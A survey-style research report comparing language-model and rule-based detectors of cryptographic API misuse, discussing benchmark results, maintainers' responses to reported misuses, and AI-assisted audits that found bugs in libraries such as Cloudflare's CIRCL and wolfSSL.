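Cho and colleagues compared CRYPTBARA with two rule-based analyzers for Python, Cryptolation and LICMA, on 636 files from PyCryptoBench and 47 files from real projects.

| Test set | Detector | Misuses found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCryptoBench | CRYPTBARA | 94 of 96 | 7 | 93.1% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| PyCryptoBench | Cryptolation | 56 of 96 | 0 | 100% | 58.3% | 73.7% |
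| PyCryptoBench | LICMA | 10 of 96 | 0 | 100% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Real files | CRYPTBARA | 21 of 26 | 3 | 87.5% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| Real files | Cryptolation | 18 of 26 | 7 | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| Real files | LICMA | 0 of 26 | 0 | – | 0% | 0% |

PyCryptoBench tests false alarms much better than CryptoAPI-Bench does, because 540 of its 636 files are safe. A detector that flagged every file would have an F1 score of only 26%. CRYPTBARA's seven false alarms were on files that imported an outdated module, such as `md5`, but never used it.

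The choice of files may have helped CRYPTBARA. PyCryptoBench has 1,836 files, and the researchers left out those that did not involve cryptographic APIs, such as tests of regular expressions. This makes sense for a cryptographic detector, but it removed types of flaws that Cryptolation covers and CRYPTBARA does not.

The real files came from security fixes in more than 20 open-source repositories. The version before each fix served as an example of misuse, and the version after it as a safe example. Some fixes had left the code insecure, so the researchers rechecked the safe files by hand.

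CRYPTBARA's 13-point lead in F1 on these files comes from finding three more misuses and raising four fewer false alarms. It found 7 of the 8 misuses that involved a poor choice of algorithm, while Cryptolation found 3. Most of the inter-procedural cases were in this group. Cryptolation found 13 of the 15 misuses that involved keys and randomness, compared with 11 for CRYPTBARA.

CRYPTBARA's lead of three misuses out of 26 could easily be due to chance. The results by category imply that CRYPTBARA found at least five misuses that Cryptolation missed, and Cryptolation found at least two that CRYPTBARA missed. If the tools were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, would occur about 45% of the time.

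False alarms were more common on the real files (3 of 21 safe files) than on the benchmark (7 of 540). In the invented codebase with 20 misuses and 980 safe calls, the benchmark's error rates would give about 20 correct alarms and 13 false ones, a precision of 61%. The error rates from the real files would give 16 correct alarms and 140 false ones, a precision of 10%. The 10% figure is very uncertain because it depends on only 21 safe files, and recently repaired code may be harder to judge than ordinary safe code.

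According to Cho and colleagues, CRYPTBARA missed two misuses on the benchmark and five in the real files because its rules did not cover them. The instruction to stay within the rules probably prevents false alarms, but it leaves CRYPTBARA with the main weakness of rule-based analyzers.

### Rules helped more than program analysis

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Cho and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that leaves out parts of a system and measures the effect. They used GPT-4o-mini and the PyCryptoBench files each time:

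| Contents of the prompt | Misuses found (of 96) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 70 | 1 | 83.8% |
| Code and dependencies | 65 | 2 | 79.8% |
| Code and rules | 89 | 7 | 92.7% |
| Code, rules and dependencies, with stepwise reasoning | 94 | 7 | 95.4% |

The rules helped the model find 19 more misuses and raised its F1 score by 8.9 points, about three-quarters of the total gain. This fits the results of Xia and colleagues, whose models also did better with a list of misuse categories.

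Giving the model dependencies without rules made the results slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that the model could not interpret so much extra information without knowing what to look for. The difference is only five misuses, so it may also be due to chance.

The last version of the prompt added both the dependencies and an instruction to reason step by step, so either could explain the final five misuses. A prompt with rules and step-by-step reasoning but no dependencies would have separated the two effects.

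This test could also underestimate the value of program analysis. Most PyCryptoBench files are short, so the model can trace a value to its source without help. Dependencies should matter more in real projects, but the ablation did not cover the 47 real files.

The choice of model affected the results more than any part of the prompt did. With the full prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an F1 score of 70.1% and Llama 3 only 42.7%, both lower than GPT-4o-mini's score when given only the code. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed all 24 misuses involving IVs, salts and iteration counts.

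The first row of the table also helps explain the earlier results for GPT-4o-mini. The model flagged all 535 safe Java programs in the tests by Masood and Vargas Martin, but here, with no rules or dependencies, it cleared 539 of 540 safe Python files. The difference must therefore come from the test programs or the wording of the prompts, such as the earlier request to look for deviations from best practices.

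Program analysis can also work well without a language model. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* describes MICRYSCOPE, which traces values through programs in several languages and checks them against eight fixed rules. It flagged 142 of 720 servers that contained cryptographic code, and its developers confirmed all 142 by hand. They also checked 100 servers it had not flagged and found misuses in 5. If those 100 were typical of the 578 unflagged servers, MICRYSCOPE missed about 29 and had a recall of roughly 83%.

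One of the servers it missed used MD5 to log in to a database service. The code called MD5 through its own wrapper function and joined several secrets into one string before hashing them, which hid their role from the analysis. A language model might have recognized the hash's purpose from names in the code such as `privateKey` and `authDetails`.

### A model trained on program slices

CRYPTBARA uses a general model with the rules explained in the prompt. In *CryptoLLM*, Baek, Lee and Kim (2024) instead fine-tuned CodeT5, a code model much smaller than GPT-4, by training it further on examples of the task. Their tool passes program slices to this model.

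CryptoLLM achieved an F1 score of 0.935 on CryptoAPI-Bench, higher than CryptoGuard, CogniCrypt and SpotBugs. However, a detector that flagged every program would score 0.886 on the version of the benchmark that Masood and Vargas Martin used.

The results on real Android apps that the model had not seen in training are more informative. With a limit of 20 minutes per app, CryptoLLM scored 0.898 and CryptoGuard at most 0.645. CryptoLLM analyzed every app, while the other tools failed on a significant share. Some of its lead may therefore come from speed and reliability, which matter to developers, rather than from more accurate detection. A longer time limit could narrow the gap.

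CryptoLLM's score fell to 0.749 on code that the researchers had deliberately altered, then rose to 0.988 after they retrained the model with additional examples. This shows that the model can learn to detect misuses written in new ways, but someone has to collect the examples and retrain it. CRYPTBARA's developers could cover a new type of misuse by adding a rule to the prompt.

### Retrieved knowledge in CryptoScope

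*CryptoScope* gives the model knowledge about cryptography instead of facts about the program. It has no program slicing, so it is a combined detector only in a loose sense. The model first summarizes the code and compares it with reference descriptions of 42 common algorithms. For other code, it follows worked examples of security checks. The tool then retrieves relevant passages from a collection of more than 12,000 short texts on cryptography, and the model uses these passages in its final analysis. For elliptic curves, the tool also runs calculations in SageMath, a mathematics program.

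The developers tested CryptoScope on 92 flawed programs from public vulnerability records, hacking competitions and their own examples. Their main measure was a "credibility score" for the relevance, information and logic of the model's answer. These are the scores with and without the tool's two main parts:

| Model | Model alone | Full tool | Without stepwise reasoning | Without retrieved texts |
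|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 | 90.1 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 53.9 | 69.4 | 65.3 | 56.2 |

The weaker model, GLM-4-Flash, lost most of its improvement without the retrieved texts. DeepSeek-V3 depended more on stepwise reasoning, perhaps because its training had already covered much of what the texts contained. All 92 programs had flaws, so these results don't measure false alarms.

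The nine flaws CryptoScope found in real projects include both API misuse and errors in cryptographic implementations. Some were familiar, such as ECB mode and a low iteration count. Two projects that generate passwords or random strings had modulo bias, which makes some characters more likely than others. For instance, if a program turns a random byte into a digit by taking the remainder after division by 10, each digit from 0 to 5 comes from 26 of the 256 possible bytes, but each digit from 6 to 9 comes from only 25. In another project, fastecdsa, a missing range check let attackers bypass signature verification.

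### When a model can dismiss an analyzer's alarms

Another approach is to run an ordinary analyzer first and have a model remove the false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested this on the OWASP Benchmark. Together, four analyzers flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. Agents that could open files and run commands then reviewed the alarms. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the SWE-agent framework, reduced the share of safe programs flagged to 6.3%.

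One of the alarms concerned this setting:

```java
getProperty("cryptoAlg2", "AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding")
```

The program uses the second value only if its configuration file does not set `cryptoAlg2`. Without the agent framework, Claude assumed that the program would use ECB. The agent opened the configuration file, found the secure mode `AES/CCM/NoPadding` and correctly dismissed the alarm.

However, the same agent also dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities, and cryptography was one of its worst areas:

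| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

Weak cryptography and weak hashing made up 18% of the real vulnerabilities but about two-thirds of those the agent wrongly dismissed. Dismissing every alarm would eliminate all false positives, so the 6.3% figure means little unless one also considers the real vulnerabilities the agent dismissed. GPT-4o-mini had made the opposite mistake on the same benchmark by flagging everything.

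Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent treated some real flaws only as departures from best practice, or assumed protections that did not exist. The agent can trace an injection flaw from an attacker's input to a dangerous command, but a call to MD5 has no such path, so the agent has to decide what the hash protects. The short benchmark programs may contain little evidence of that.

Agents also kept some false alarms about weak cryptography because of code unrelated to the strength of the encryption. In the failures that the researchers examined, the code printed error details to the user, and the agents reported this as a vulnerability.

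In a separate test on general flaws in C and C++, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 recognized 21 of 22 false alarms. When Claude received the files the agent had read but could not investigate step by step, it recognized only 8. If the same holds for cryptographic code, a detector may gain more by letting a current model search for context than by preparing a list of dependencies for it, as CRYPTBARA does.

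How the filter handles errors also affects how many flaws it loses. *QASecClaw* (2026), a filter for general security alarms, keeps every alarm in a batch if the model fails to respond or gives a badly formatted answer. The scanners that Evron criticized instead treated a bad answer as proof that the code was safe.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) argues that a language model should not make the final decision to dismiss an alarm. A single run that triggers the error confirms a bug, but dismissing the alarm requires showing that no run triggers it. In the paper's tool, EVIDENT, the model reconstructs the missing context, and program analysis then tries to prove that the error cannot occur.

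The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs. Versions that left the decision to the model were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate but missed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. Accuracy is misleading here because dismissing all 200 warnings would be 80% accurate.

This approach would suit some cryptographic alarms. Program analysis could prove, for example, that the iteration count of 0 in Apache Jackrabbit Oak never reaches the encryption call, but not that an MD5 value has no security purpose, because that depends on how people use the value.

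### Finding the cryptographic code

A combined detector can check only the code that its first step finds. CRYPTBARA's list of 204 classes and functions does not cover every library, and its analysis can miss calls that a program constructs while running. CRYPTBARA took 56 seconds per file on a laptop, for files that averaged 54 lines. The program analysis took 41 of those seconds and the five model queries took 15.

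Scanners with fixed rules are much faster. *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them* (Näther and Hirsch, 2026) describes one that searches for keys, certificates and cryptographic calls. It processed 57,610 files from ten services in under six minutes and found 370 such items. CRYPTBARA would take 37 days to process the same number of files. On a benchmark, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.75 for finding cryptographic items, so a detector that relied on it would miss some code.

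Language models can help narrow the search at an earlier stage. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) used five locally run models to classify 65,295 Fedora Linux packages by whether they involved cryptography. The models received each package's name, description and direct dependencies but not its code. A package counted as cryptographic if at least three models classified it that way.

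The researchers checked 390 packages by hand. The vote had an F1 score of 0.72 at first, below the best single model's 0.77. After they adjusted the prompts, the vote's score rose to 0.86, with a recall of 95%. They adjusted the prompts using the same 390 packages, so the score on new packages could be lower. They also chose equal numbers of packages for each possible vote count, so the sample is very different from Fedora as a whole, where most packages received no votes.

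Five models did not provide five independent opinions. For n models whose answers have an average correlation of ρ, Hirsch and colleagues estimate the number of independent opinions as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five models with a correlation of 0.52 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.52), or about 1.6, independent opinions. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about two. CRYPTBARA's five answers come from a single model, so they could be even more alike.

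Language models can also be unreliable when asked whether code contains cryptography. Hirsch and colleagues note that the team behind Cryptoscope, a static analyzer unrelated to the similarly named CryptoScope, used GPT-4o and Mistral Large to label code as cryptographic or not. The labels were poor enough that people had to check them.

### Models that write rules

A language model could also write rules in advance for an ordinary analyzer. The analyzer would keep its speed and consistency, and experts could review the rules before use. Xiong and Zhang mention earlier research in which models identified where untrusted data enters a program and where it becomes dangerous, so that an analyzer could trace the path between them. For cryptography, a model could look for functions that accept keys or wrap a hash such as MD5, to extend hand-made lists like CRYPTBARA's.

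*Automatic Generation of a Cryptography Misuse Taxonomy Using Large Language Models* (2025) covers an earlier part of this process. Its tool, CryMisTa, uses a language model to detect misuses in C/C++, Java, Python and Go, summarize them and sort them into categories. It supports five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Experts could use the categories to find rules that an analyzer lacks, but a person or another model still has to turn each category into a precise rule that the analyzer can run, then test that rule on safe code.

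## How maintainers responded to reported misuses

The developers who maintain a real project decide what counts as a misuse in its code, a decision that researchers make in benchmarks. Three research groups reported cryptographic misuses to maintainers of open-source projects and recorded the replies. Maintainers rejected most of the reports from rule-based analyzers but accepted nearly all of the GPT-4 reports they answered. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose what to report. In each study, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in five of the reported misuses by the time of publication.

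### Why maintainers rejected analyzer reports

In *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses*, Zhang, Kabir and colleagues ran analyzers including CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt on 200 popular Apache projects. They mention six tools in the abstract but five in their account of this experiment. They sampled 15 projects from each tool's results, checked the alarms by hand and confirmed that 416 matched a known misuse pattern. From these they chose at most seven for each of 12 Java classes, which gave 57 reports. They sent each report as a pull request (a proposal to change the code) that included the location, the danger and the tool's advice.

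Maintainers rejected 30 of the 57 reports, agreed with 17 and did not answer 10. They accepted a code change in only 9 cases. They gave these reasons for the rejections:

| Reason | Reports |
|---|---|
| The code has no security purpose | 16 |
| The code is outdated or used only for testing | 10 |
| Nobody has demonstrated an attack | 4 |

Apache Phoenix, which adds SQL queries to a database, uses MD5 to compare columns and offers it to users as an SQL function. Its developers replied, "Neither of these needs a cryptographic hash." Another project used Java's `Random` to choose which server to exchange status messages with. Some test code deliberately accepted every certificate, and its developers pointed out that they never ship it.

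Maintainers' responses depended heavily on the type of misuse. They agreed with 5 of 7 reports about ciphers and 4 of 5 about settings for password-based encryption, such as the iteration count. They agreed with none of the 7 reports about keystores or the 7 about `SecureRandom`.

Even when maintainers agreed with a report, the tool's advice often lacked the detail they needed to act on it. One tool recommended replacing `AES/ECB/PKCS5PADDING` with `AES/CBC/PKCS5PADDING`. Making only that change can cause a runtime error because CBC also needs an initialization vector. The advice was also dated, since CRYPTBARA's developers list CBC among the insecure modes their tool reports. Other repairs required work outside the code. To restore a missing certificate check, for instance, developers had to obtain certificate files and configure the program to use them.

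### GPT-4's findings in popular repositories

Xia and colleagues scanned popular GitHub repositories with GPT-4, using the category list and validation pass that had worked best in their earlier tests. They started with the top 200 Java repositories and 895 popular Python repositories. They excluded tutorials, hacking toolkits, projects meant only for local use, and experiments such as Chaos, which automatically merges changes from the public. From the rest, they selected the 86 Java files and 89 Python files that contained cryptographic operations.

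GPT-4 flagged 37 misuses in the Java files and 38 in the Python files. The researchers judged 10 of these 75 to be false alarms, which implies a precision of about 87% on files already chosen for their cryptographic code.

They reported the rest to maintainers, through private security advisories where possible:

| Type of misuse | Reported | Accepted | Rejected | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
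| Weak settings, such as low iteration counts or static salts | 27 | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| Broken algorithms, such as DES | 22 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Hardcoded credentials | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Predictable random values | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Outdated TLS versions | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 66 | 46 | 3 | 17 |

Maintainers answered 26 of the 37 Java reports and accepted all 26. They answered 23 of the 29 Python reports and accepted 20.

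The paper's counts do not fully agree. Removing one false alarm from 37 Java findings should leave 36 reports, but the paper lists 37. The abstract gives 63 misuses, which equals the 66 reports minus the 3 rejections. If the researchers calculated it that way, the 63 "discovered" misuses include 17 that no maintainer had confirmed.

The original paper, from July 2024, reports 63 misuses, with 46 acknowledged and 6 fixed. The abstract of the March 2026 version also reports 63 misuses, but with 47 confirmed and 7 fixed. Either maintainers made little progress in those 20 months, or the researchers did not recheck every case.

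### CRYPTBARA's 22 reports

Cho and colleagues ran CRYPTBARA on Python repositories with more than 5,000 GitHub stars. It flagged 172 potential misuses in 34 repositories. After manual review, the researchers reported 22 that they considered potentially exploitable.

By August 2025, maintainers had fixed 4 of the 22 reported misuses and were discussing 11. They considered the other 7 low-risk and did not plan to fix them. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes all 22 as confirmed and in need of urgent attention. The 150 unreported findings are not necessarily false alarms, so these numbers can't be used to calculate CRYPTBARA's precision.

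One of the four repairs was in DB-GPT, a framework for AI data applications. Its developers raised an iteration count from 100,000 to 800,000.

A second project had acknowledged its flaw but not yet fixed it. In shortened form, its code creates a key and an IV like this:

```python
key = hashlib.sha1(user_id.encode()).digest()[:16]
iv = hashlib.sha256(key).digest()[:16]
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
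```

The key looks like a more serious problem than the reused IV that Cho and colleagues describe. The key is only a hash of the user's ID, so anyone who knows the ID can compute the key and decrypt the messages, even with a random IV.

### Why acknowledged flaws stay in the code

Of the 46 misuses that maintainers acknowledged in the GPT-4 study, 23 were awaiting a fix in a future release. Compatibility concerns blocked fixes for another 11, and speed concerns blocked fixes for 6.

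Fixing a misuse can leave a program unable to read its old data, as with the hardcoded key in Apache Meecrowave. For example, if developers raise the iteration count for password-based encryption from 1,000 to 600,000, the same password will produce a different key. They might use the new count for new files and keep the old one for reading existing files, but a detector could still flag the old code.

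Xia and colleagues report that Apache Druid's maintainers fixed weak key generation but later reversed the change because of user demands. A study that counted fixes before the reversal would have recorded this one as a success.

The fix for a separate flaw in Druid can inconvenience users. Druid can authenticate users through Kerberos, a login protocol common in company networks, and it signs the resulting cookies with a secret. If the administrator had not set a secret, Druid generated one with `ThreadLocalRandom`, which is not cryptographically secure. Version 35.0.0 removes this fallback, so services that use Kerberos will not start until an administrator sets a secret. Kumar (2025) rates the flaw "low" in the project's announcement, *CVE-2025-59390*, but the vulnerability database OSV (2025) lists it as "critical".

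Speed can conflict with security too. The developers of a popular commercial VPN acknowledged that their initialization vector was not random, but they prioritized performance. High iteration counts unavoidably slow down legitimate logins as well as an attacker's guesses.

Other maintainers doubt that an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Zhang and colleagues reported an RSA key that was too short, the developers replied that they were "unable to identify any security impact" and asked for a demonstration. This would be difficult to provide because the researchers would have to break a key of that length.

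Official guidelines can persuade maintainers without a demonstration. The developers of Twisted, a Python networking library, first defended 1,024-bit keys for DSA, an older signature algorithm. They changed their minds when Xia and colleagues showed them that the US standards agency NIST had deprecated keys of that length. The report about the short RSA key had cited only a CWE entry.

Xia filed a report with Apache DeltaSpike about the single-hash key derivation that GPT-4 recognized in the benchmark tests. The report cites an internet standard that recommends at least 1,000 iterations and newer OWASP advice that recommends 600,000 for a common variant. It suggests replacing the single hash with a standard derivation function.

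Maintainers may also not know that a recommendation has changed. The maintainers of Elasticsearch, a search engine, dealt with an outdated TLS version in 2019. They did not do the same for TLS 1.0, which the internet's standards body deprecated in March 2021, until Xia and colleagues reported the oversight. Some maintainers told the researchers that they struggled to keep up with new standards without a dedicated security team.

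### Comparing GPT-4 with the analyzers

Xia and colleagues contrast GPT-4's acceptance rates of 100% for Java and 87% for Python with 30% for the analyzers. These rates are not directly comparable. The 30% includes reports that nobody answered, while GPT-4's rates exclude them. Using the same denominators for both gives a fairer picture:

| Outcome | Analyzers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, among answered reports | 17 of 47 (36%) | 46 of 49 (94%) |
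| Agreement, among all reports | 17 of 57 (30%) | 46 of 66 (70%) |
| Fixed, among all reports | 9 of 57 (16%) | 6 of 66 (9%) |

GPT-4 leads clearly on agreement but not on completed fixes, although maintainers were still working on 23 more of its findings.

The two sets of reports also covered different misuses. Zhang and colleagues spread their 57 reports across Java classes, so 14 concerned keystores and `SecureRandom`, and maintainers agreed with none of those 14. About three-quarters of the GPT-4 reports concerned broken algorithms and weak settings, and maintainers accepted 34 of those 49 (69%). They agreed with a similar share of the analyzer reports in the closest categories, ciphers and password-based encryption (9 of 12, or 75%). However, broken algorithms can also include weak hashes, and adding the 7 analyzer reports about hashes lowers agreement to 10 of 19 (53%).

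Both groups removed false alarms by hand before contacting maintainers, but they applied different standards. Zhang and colleagues kept an alarm if the code matched a published misuse pattern. Xia and colleagues reported the misuses they believed posed a real threat, so their judgment improved GPT-4's acceptance rate. If Zhang and colleagues had also screened out the 26 reports that maintainers rejected as test code, outdated code or code with no security purpose, maintainers would have agreed with 17 of the analyzers' 21 remaining answered reports, or 81%. This is a best case, since an outsider could not have recognized all 26 in advance.

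The projects and the timing also differed. Zhang and colleagues contacted only Apache projects, at least two years before Xia and colleagues contacted theirs. Xia and colleagues left out projects whose maintainers seemed unlikely to care about security. A fairer comparison would run both kinds of detector on the same projects and have reviewers screen the alarms without knowing which detector raised them.

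### Missed misuses and unproven attacks

These scans, like the study of Go projects, do not measure recall, because the researchers checked the alarms but did not systematically search the remaining code for missed misuses. GPT-4 could have missed half of the misuses in the scanned files and still had the same acceptance rate.

Xia and colleagues tested whether older analyzers could find the misuses that maintainers had acknowledged. According to their online appendix, *Usability Study*, CryptoGuard found 3 of the 47 and LICMA, which has only six rules, found 2. The 2024 paper instead refers to 40 acknowledged misuses, of which the analyzers found 15%. Both versions favor GPT-4 because they include only misuses that GPT-4 had found, which leaves out any that CryptoGuard found and GPT-4 missed.

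The researchers could have estimated recall, since GPT-4 scanned only 175 files. They could have read a random sample of the files in which it reported nothing, much as MICRYSCOPE's developers checked 100 unflagged servers. They could also have run CryptoGuard on all the Java files, checked which of its alarms were real, and counted how many of those misuses GPT-4 had found. This second method would still miss any misuse that both detectors overlook.

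A maintainer's decision to accept a report does not prove that an attacker could exploit the misuse. The maintainer may accept it because the fix is easy, as in DB-GPT, where the fix meant changing one number. Twisted's developers accepted the report they received because of a guideline, without seeing an attack.

A maintainer's rejection of a report does not prove that the code is safe. Maintainers usually know what their code is for, but they may not know every attack or how other people use the software. Phoenix's developers can vouch for their own use of MD5 to compare columns, but they cannot know whether a user relies on the MD5 function in SQL to protect passwords.

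## What AI audits have found inside cryptographic libraries

Most of the misuses that researchers reported to maintainers were in programs that call a cryptographic library. An AI audit can also look for errors inside the library, which leave even the programs that call it correctly vulnerable.

A misuse scan checks whether a call uses a safe key, mode or setting. In an AI audit, an agent gets a whole repository, reads the code, and writes a small program to test for a flaw it suspects. For example, if it suspects that a function returns wrong results for large inputs, it can run the function on a large input and compare the output with an exact calculation. The test result is better evidence than the model's opinion, but someone still has to decide whether the error matters to users.

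### Seven bugs in Cloudflare's CIRCL

In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe an audit of CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental Go library for advanced and post-quantum cryptography. They work with zkSecurity, a firm that sells an AI auditor called zkao. The team scanned several open-source projects with general models, first using a simple prompt and then adding "skills", which are instructions that the firm's experts maintain. The team also ran zkao on important projects where the models had found real flaws.

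The CIRCL audit produced many candidate findings. The team checked them by hand and published seven, all of which Cloudflare has fixed. General models with skills found six of these, and zkao found the other.

| Bug | AI's severity rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold RSA: rounded numbers in key shares | Critical | Low |
| Equality proof: the prover chooses the security level | High | Low |
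| Aggregate signatures: no check that the messages differ | Medium | High |
| Equality proof: numbers with opposite signs look the same | High | Low |
| Public-key encryption: a skipped check on pre-shared keys | Medium | Medium (already reported by someone else) |
| Threshold RSA: 64-bit integers where larger ones are needed | High | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption: wrong shares for "AND" | Critical | Critical |

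**Threshold RSA** lets a group hold a signing key jointly. With a threshold of 20, any 20 members can sign together, but 19 cannot. To set this up, CIRCL hides the secret key a₀ in a polynomial with random coefficients:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₁₉x¹⁹

Member number x receives f(x) as a key share. Twenty shares are enough to determine the polynomial, and therefore the key. The coefficients are very large integers, and CIRCL stored them correctly, but it calculated the powers of x like this:

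```go
xi := int64(math.Pow(float64(x), float64(i)))
```

The type `float64` has 53 binary digits of precision, so it cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵. For member 7, the last power is 7¹⁹ = 11,398,895,185,373,143. This number is odd, but `float64` can hold only even integers at this size, so the result is wrong by at least 1. The code then multiplies that result by a huge coefficient. Even larger powers can overflow a 64-bit integer.

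Members therefore received wrong key shares. Depending on the group's size and threshold, signing either failed or used shares that looked normal but did not reconstruct the intended key. A test with a small group would not reveal the problem because the powers stay small. With five members and a threshold of three, none is larger than 25. The agent rated the bug critical because it broke the protocol's correctness, while Cloudflare rated it low, citing a low likelihood.

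**Attribute-based encryption** lets a sender encrypt a message under a policy, such as "doctor AND cardiology", instead of naming the recipients. Each user's key carries that user's attributes. In simplified form, an AND policy splits a secret into shares that are useless separately. If the secret is 42 and arithmetic is modulo 100, the shares could be 75 and 67, because 75 + 67 = 142, which reduces to 42. A user with only the first share learns nothing about the secret, since the other share could be any number.

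One line of CIRCL's calculation of the AND shares was wrong, so the policy did not keep out users who lacked a required attribute. This defeated the scheme's purpose, and both zkSecurity's tool and Cloudflare rated the bug critical.

A reader on Hacker News wondered why no test had checked that decryption fails without a required attribute. Someone replied that general tests for this are harder to write than they seem, although looking carefully at some example shares should have revealed the error. Tests that only check whether authorized users can decrypt would probably have passed.

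### False reports and blind spots

The AI rated four of the seven bugs as more severe than Cloudflare did, one as less severe and two the same. Chaliasos and Pham's *AI meets Cryptography 3* (2026), about an audit of Bron Labs' Go library bron-crypto, suggests a reason for the high ratings. The harm from a library bug depends on the programs that call the library. The model has no access to those programs, so it seems to base its ratings on the worst case.

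One of the bron-crypto bugs was in a function that should report whether a point lies on an elliptic curve:

```go
return err != nil // should be err == nil
```

The underlying check returns an error for points not on the curve, so this function accepted bad points and rejected good ones. Accepting bad points can let an attacker extract a private key. The AI rated the bug's severity high, but Bron Labs rated it medium. The library's own protocols never use the function, so only outside programs that load points through Go's standard interface were at risk.

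In another bug, the code should have combined two encrypted pieces of a key share, x′ and x″, as 3x′ + x″, but it calculated x′ + 3x″. The bug did not leak the key, but the wrong shares could leave a group unable to sign, so a wallet's owners might be unable to move their money. A detector has to check the code against the protocol's requirements to catch this mistake, because both formulas are ordinary code and would pass a fixed rule about keys or cipher modes.

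Chaliasos and Pham call the bron-crypto bugs essentially typos, which even older models can find with popular tools. They also report that repeated runs with the same model and a similar prompt find roughly the same bugs. To find others, an auditor has to change the harness, the software that divides the code, gives the model context and coordinates several agents. zkSecurity sells such a harness, so the firm has an interest in this conclusion, but duplicate bug reports from independent researchers are consistent with it.

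The number of false reports is less clear. Chaliasos and Pham write about CIRCL that "AI candidate findings are cheap while trustworthy reports are not." When the Hacker News reader asked how many candidate findings had yielded the seven bugs, someone who works on zkao answered another of the reader's questions but gave no number.

The bron-crypto audit used one model to find flaws and a second to check them, and ended with 30 findings. Chaliasos and Pham describe four in detail. Bron Labs fixed the rest before the team had time to validate them, which suggests that many were real defects. Based on the team's own checks alone, however, the precision could be anywhere from 13% to 100%.

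The problem is common among companies that sell AI audits. ZK/SEC Quarterly's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, also from zkSecurity, notes that a vendor can easily show that its tool produces findings but will find it much harder to show that those findings are valid.

### A forgery in code with an earlier fix

Anthropic scanned CIRCL separately in April 2026 and found a more serious signature flaw. *ANT-2026-7R9KHDAS · cloudflare/circl* describes a universal forgery in one of the library's two configurations for BLS signatures, where an attacker could make CIRCL accept a forged signature on any message under any honest user's key.

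The cause was a missing check combined with a shortcut. Verification needs to divide by several numbers, and division is slow in this kind of arithmetic. CIRCL therefore multiplied the numbers together, inverted the product once, and recovered the individual inverses from it. This fails if any of the numbers is zero. CIRCL did not reject a special signature value that led to a zero. The zero corrupted the calculation for the legitimate values too, and the final comparison then succeeded.

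The researcher who reported the flaw tested the proposed repairs on a version of CIRCL that already contained the fix for zkSecurity's bug in aggregate signatures. That fix had changed how CIRCL verifies aggregate signatures, but the forgery still worked in that version. zkSecurity's account of its seven bugs does not include this flaw. Code that an AI audit has just helped to repair can therefore still contain a worse flaw.

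The researcher's message to Cloudflare also shows the value of running code. The researcher had a mathematics degree but could not vouch for Claude's explanation. They were sure of the flaw only because a short test program showed CIRCL accepting the forgery. The scan had produced four other findings, which the researcher described as less severe and offered to send immediately or after validation. Cloudflare released a patch on June 21, 66 days after the report.

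### Certificate and signature checks in wolfSSL and OpenSSL

wolfSSL is a TLS library written in C, often used in small devices. One of its 2026 flaws, CVE-2026-5194, affected certificate validation. An authority signs a digest, a short fingerprint of the certificate's contents, and the client must check that the digest has the right length and comes from the right hash function. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31721 · Wolfssl · Wolfssl* (2026), wolfSSL lacked these checks for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, if either of two other signature algorithms was also enabled. It could therefore accept a digest that was too short, and shorter digests are easier to match with a forged certificate.

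The vulnerability record credits Nicholas Carlini with finding the flaw and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. A record from CIRCL (2026), a Luxembourg security center unrelated to Cloudflare's library of the same name, quotes a news report that attributes the discovery to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. wolfSSL fixed the flaw in version 5.9.1.

Mythos Preview also found two wolfSSL flaws that resemble mistakes in calling programs:

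- Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* concerns repeated nonces in TLS 1.2 connections that use the cipher ARIA in GCM mode. The library chooses these nonces itself, so the calling program could not have prevented the repetition. Claude rated the flaw high and the maintainer rated it medium.
- Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* concerns a signature scheme called ECCSI. wolfSSL did not check that the two numbers in a signature were within the permitted range, which allowed forgeries. Claude and the maintainer both rated this flaw high.

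Claude found the nonce flaw by reading the code, and nobody had reproduced it by running the code when Anthropic recorded the finding. The maintainer still accepted the finding. An AI audit can find a real flaw without a test, but the maintainer then has to do more work to confirm it. Some fixes came quickly. For example, wolfSSL released a patch for another Anthropic report after 13 days, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026).

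wolfSSL's own vulnerability list includes other errors in certificate validation. In CVE-2026-6731, the library could accept a certificate for a domain that the issuing authority had no permission to cover, if the domain appeared in an older name field. The entry does not name a finder, so it is not evidence for or against AI audits.

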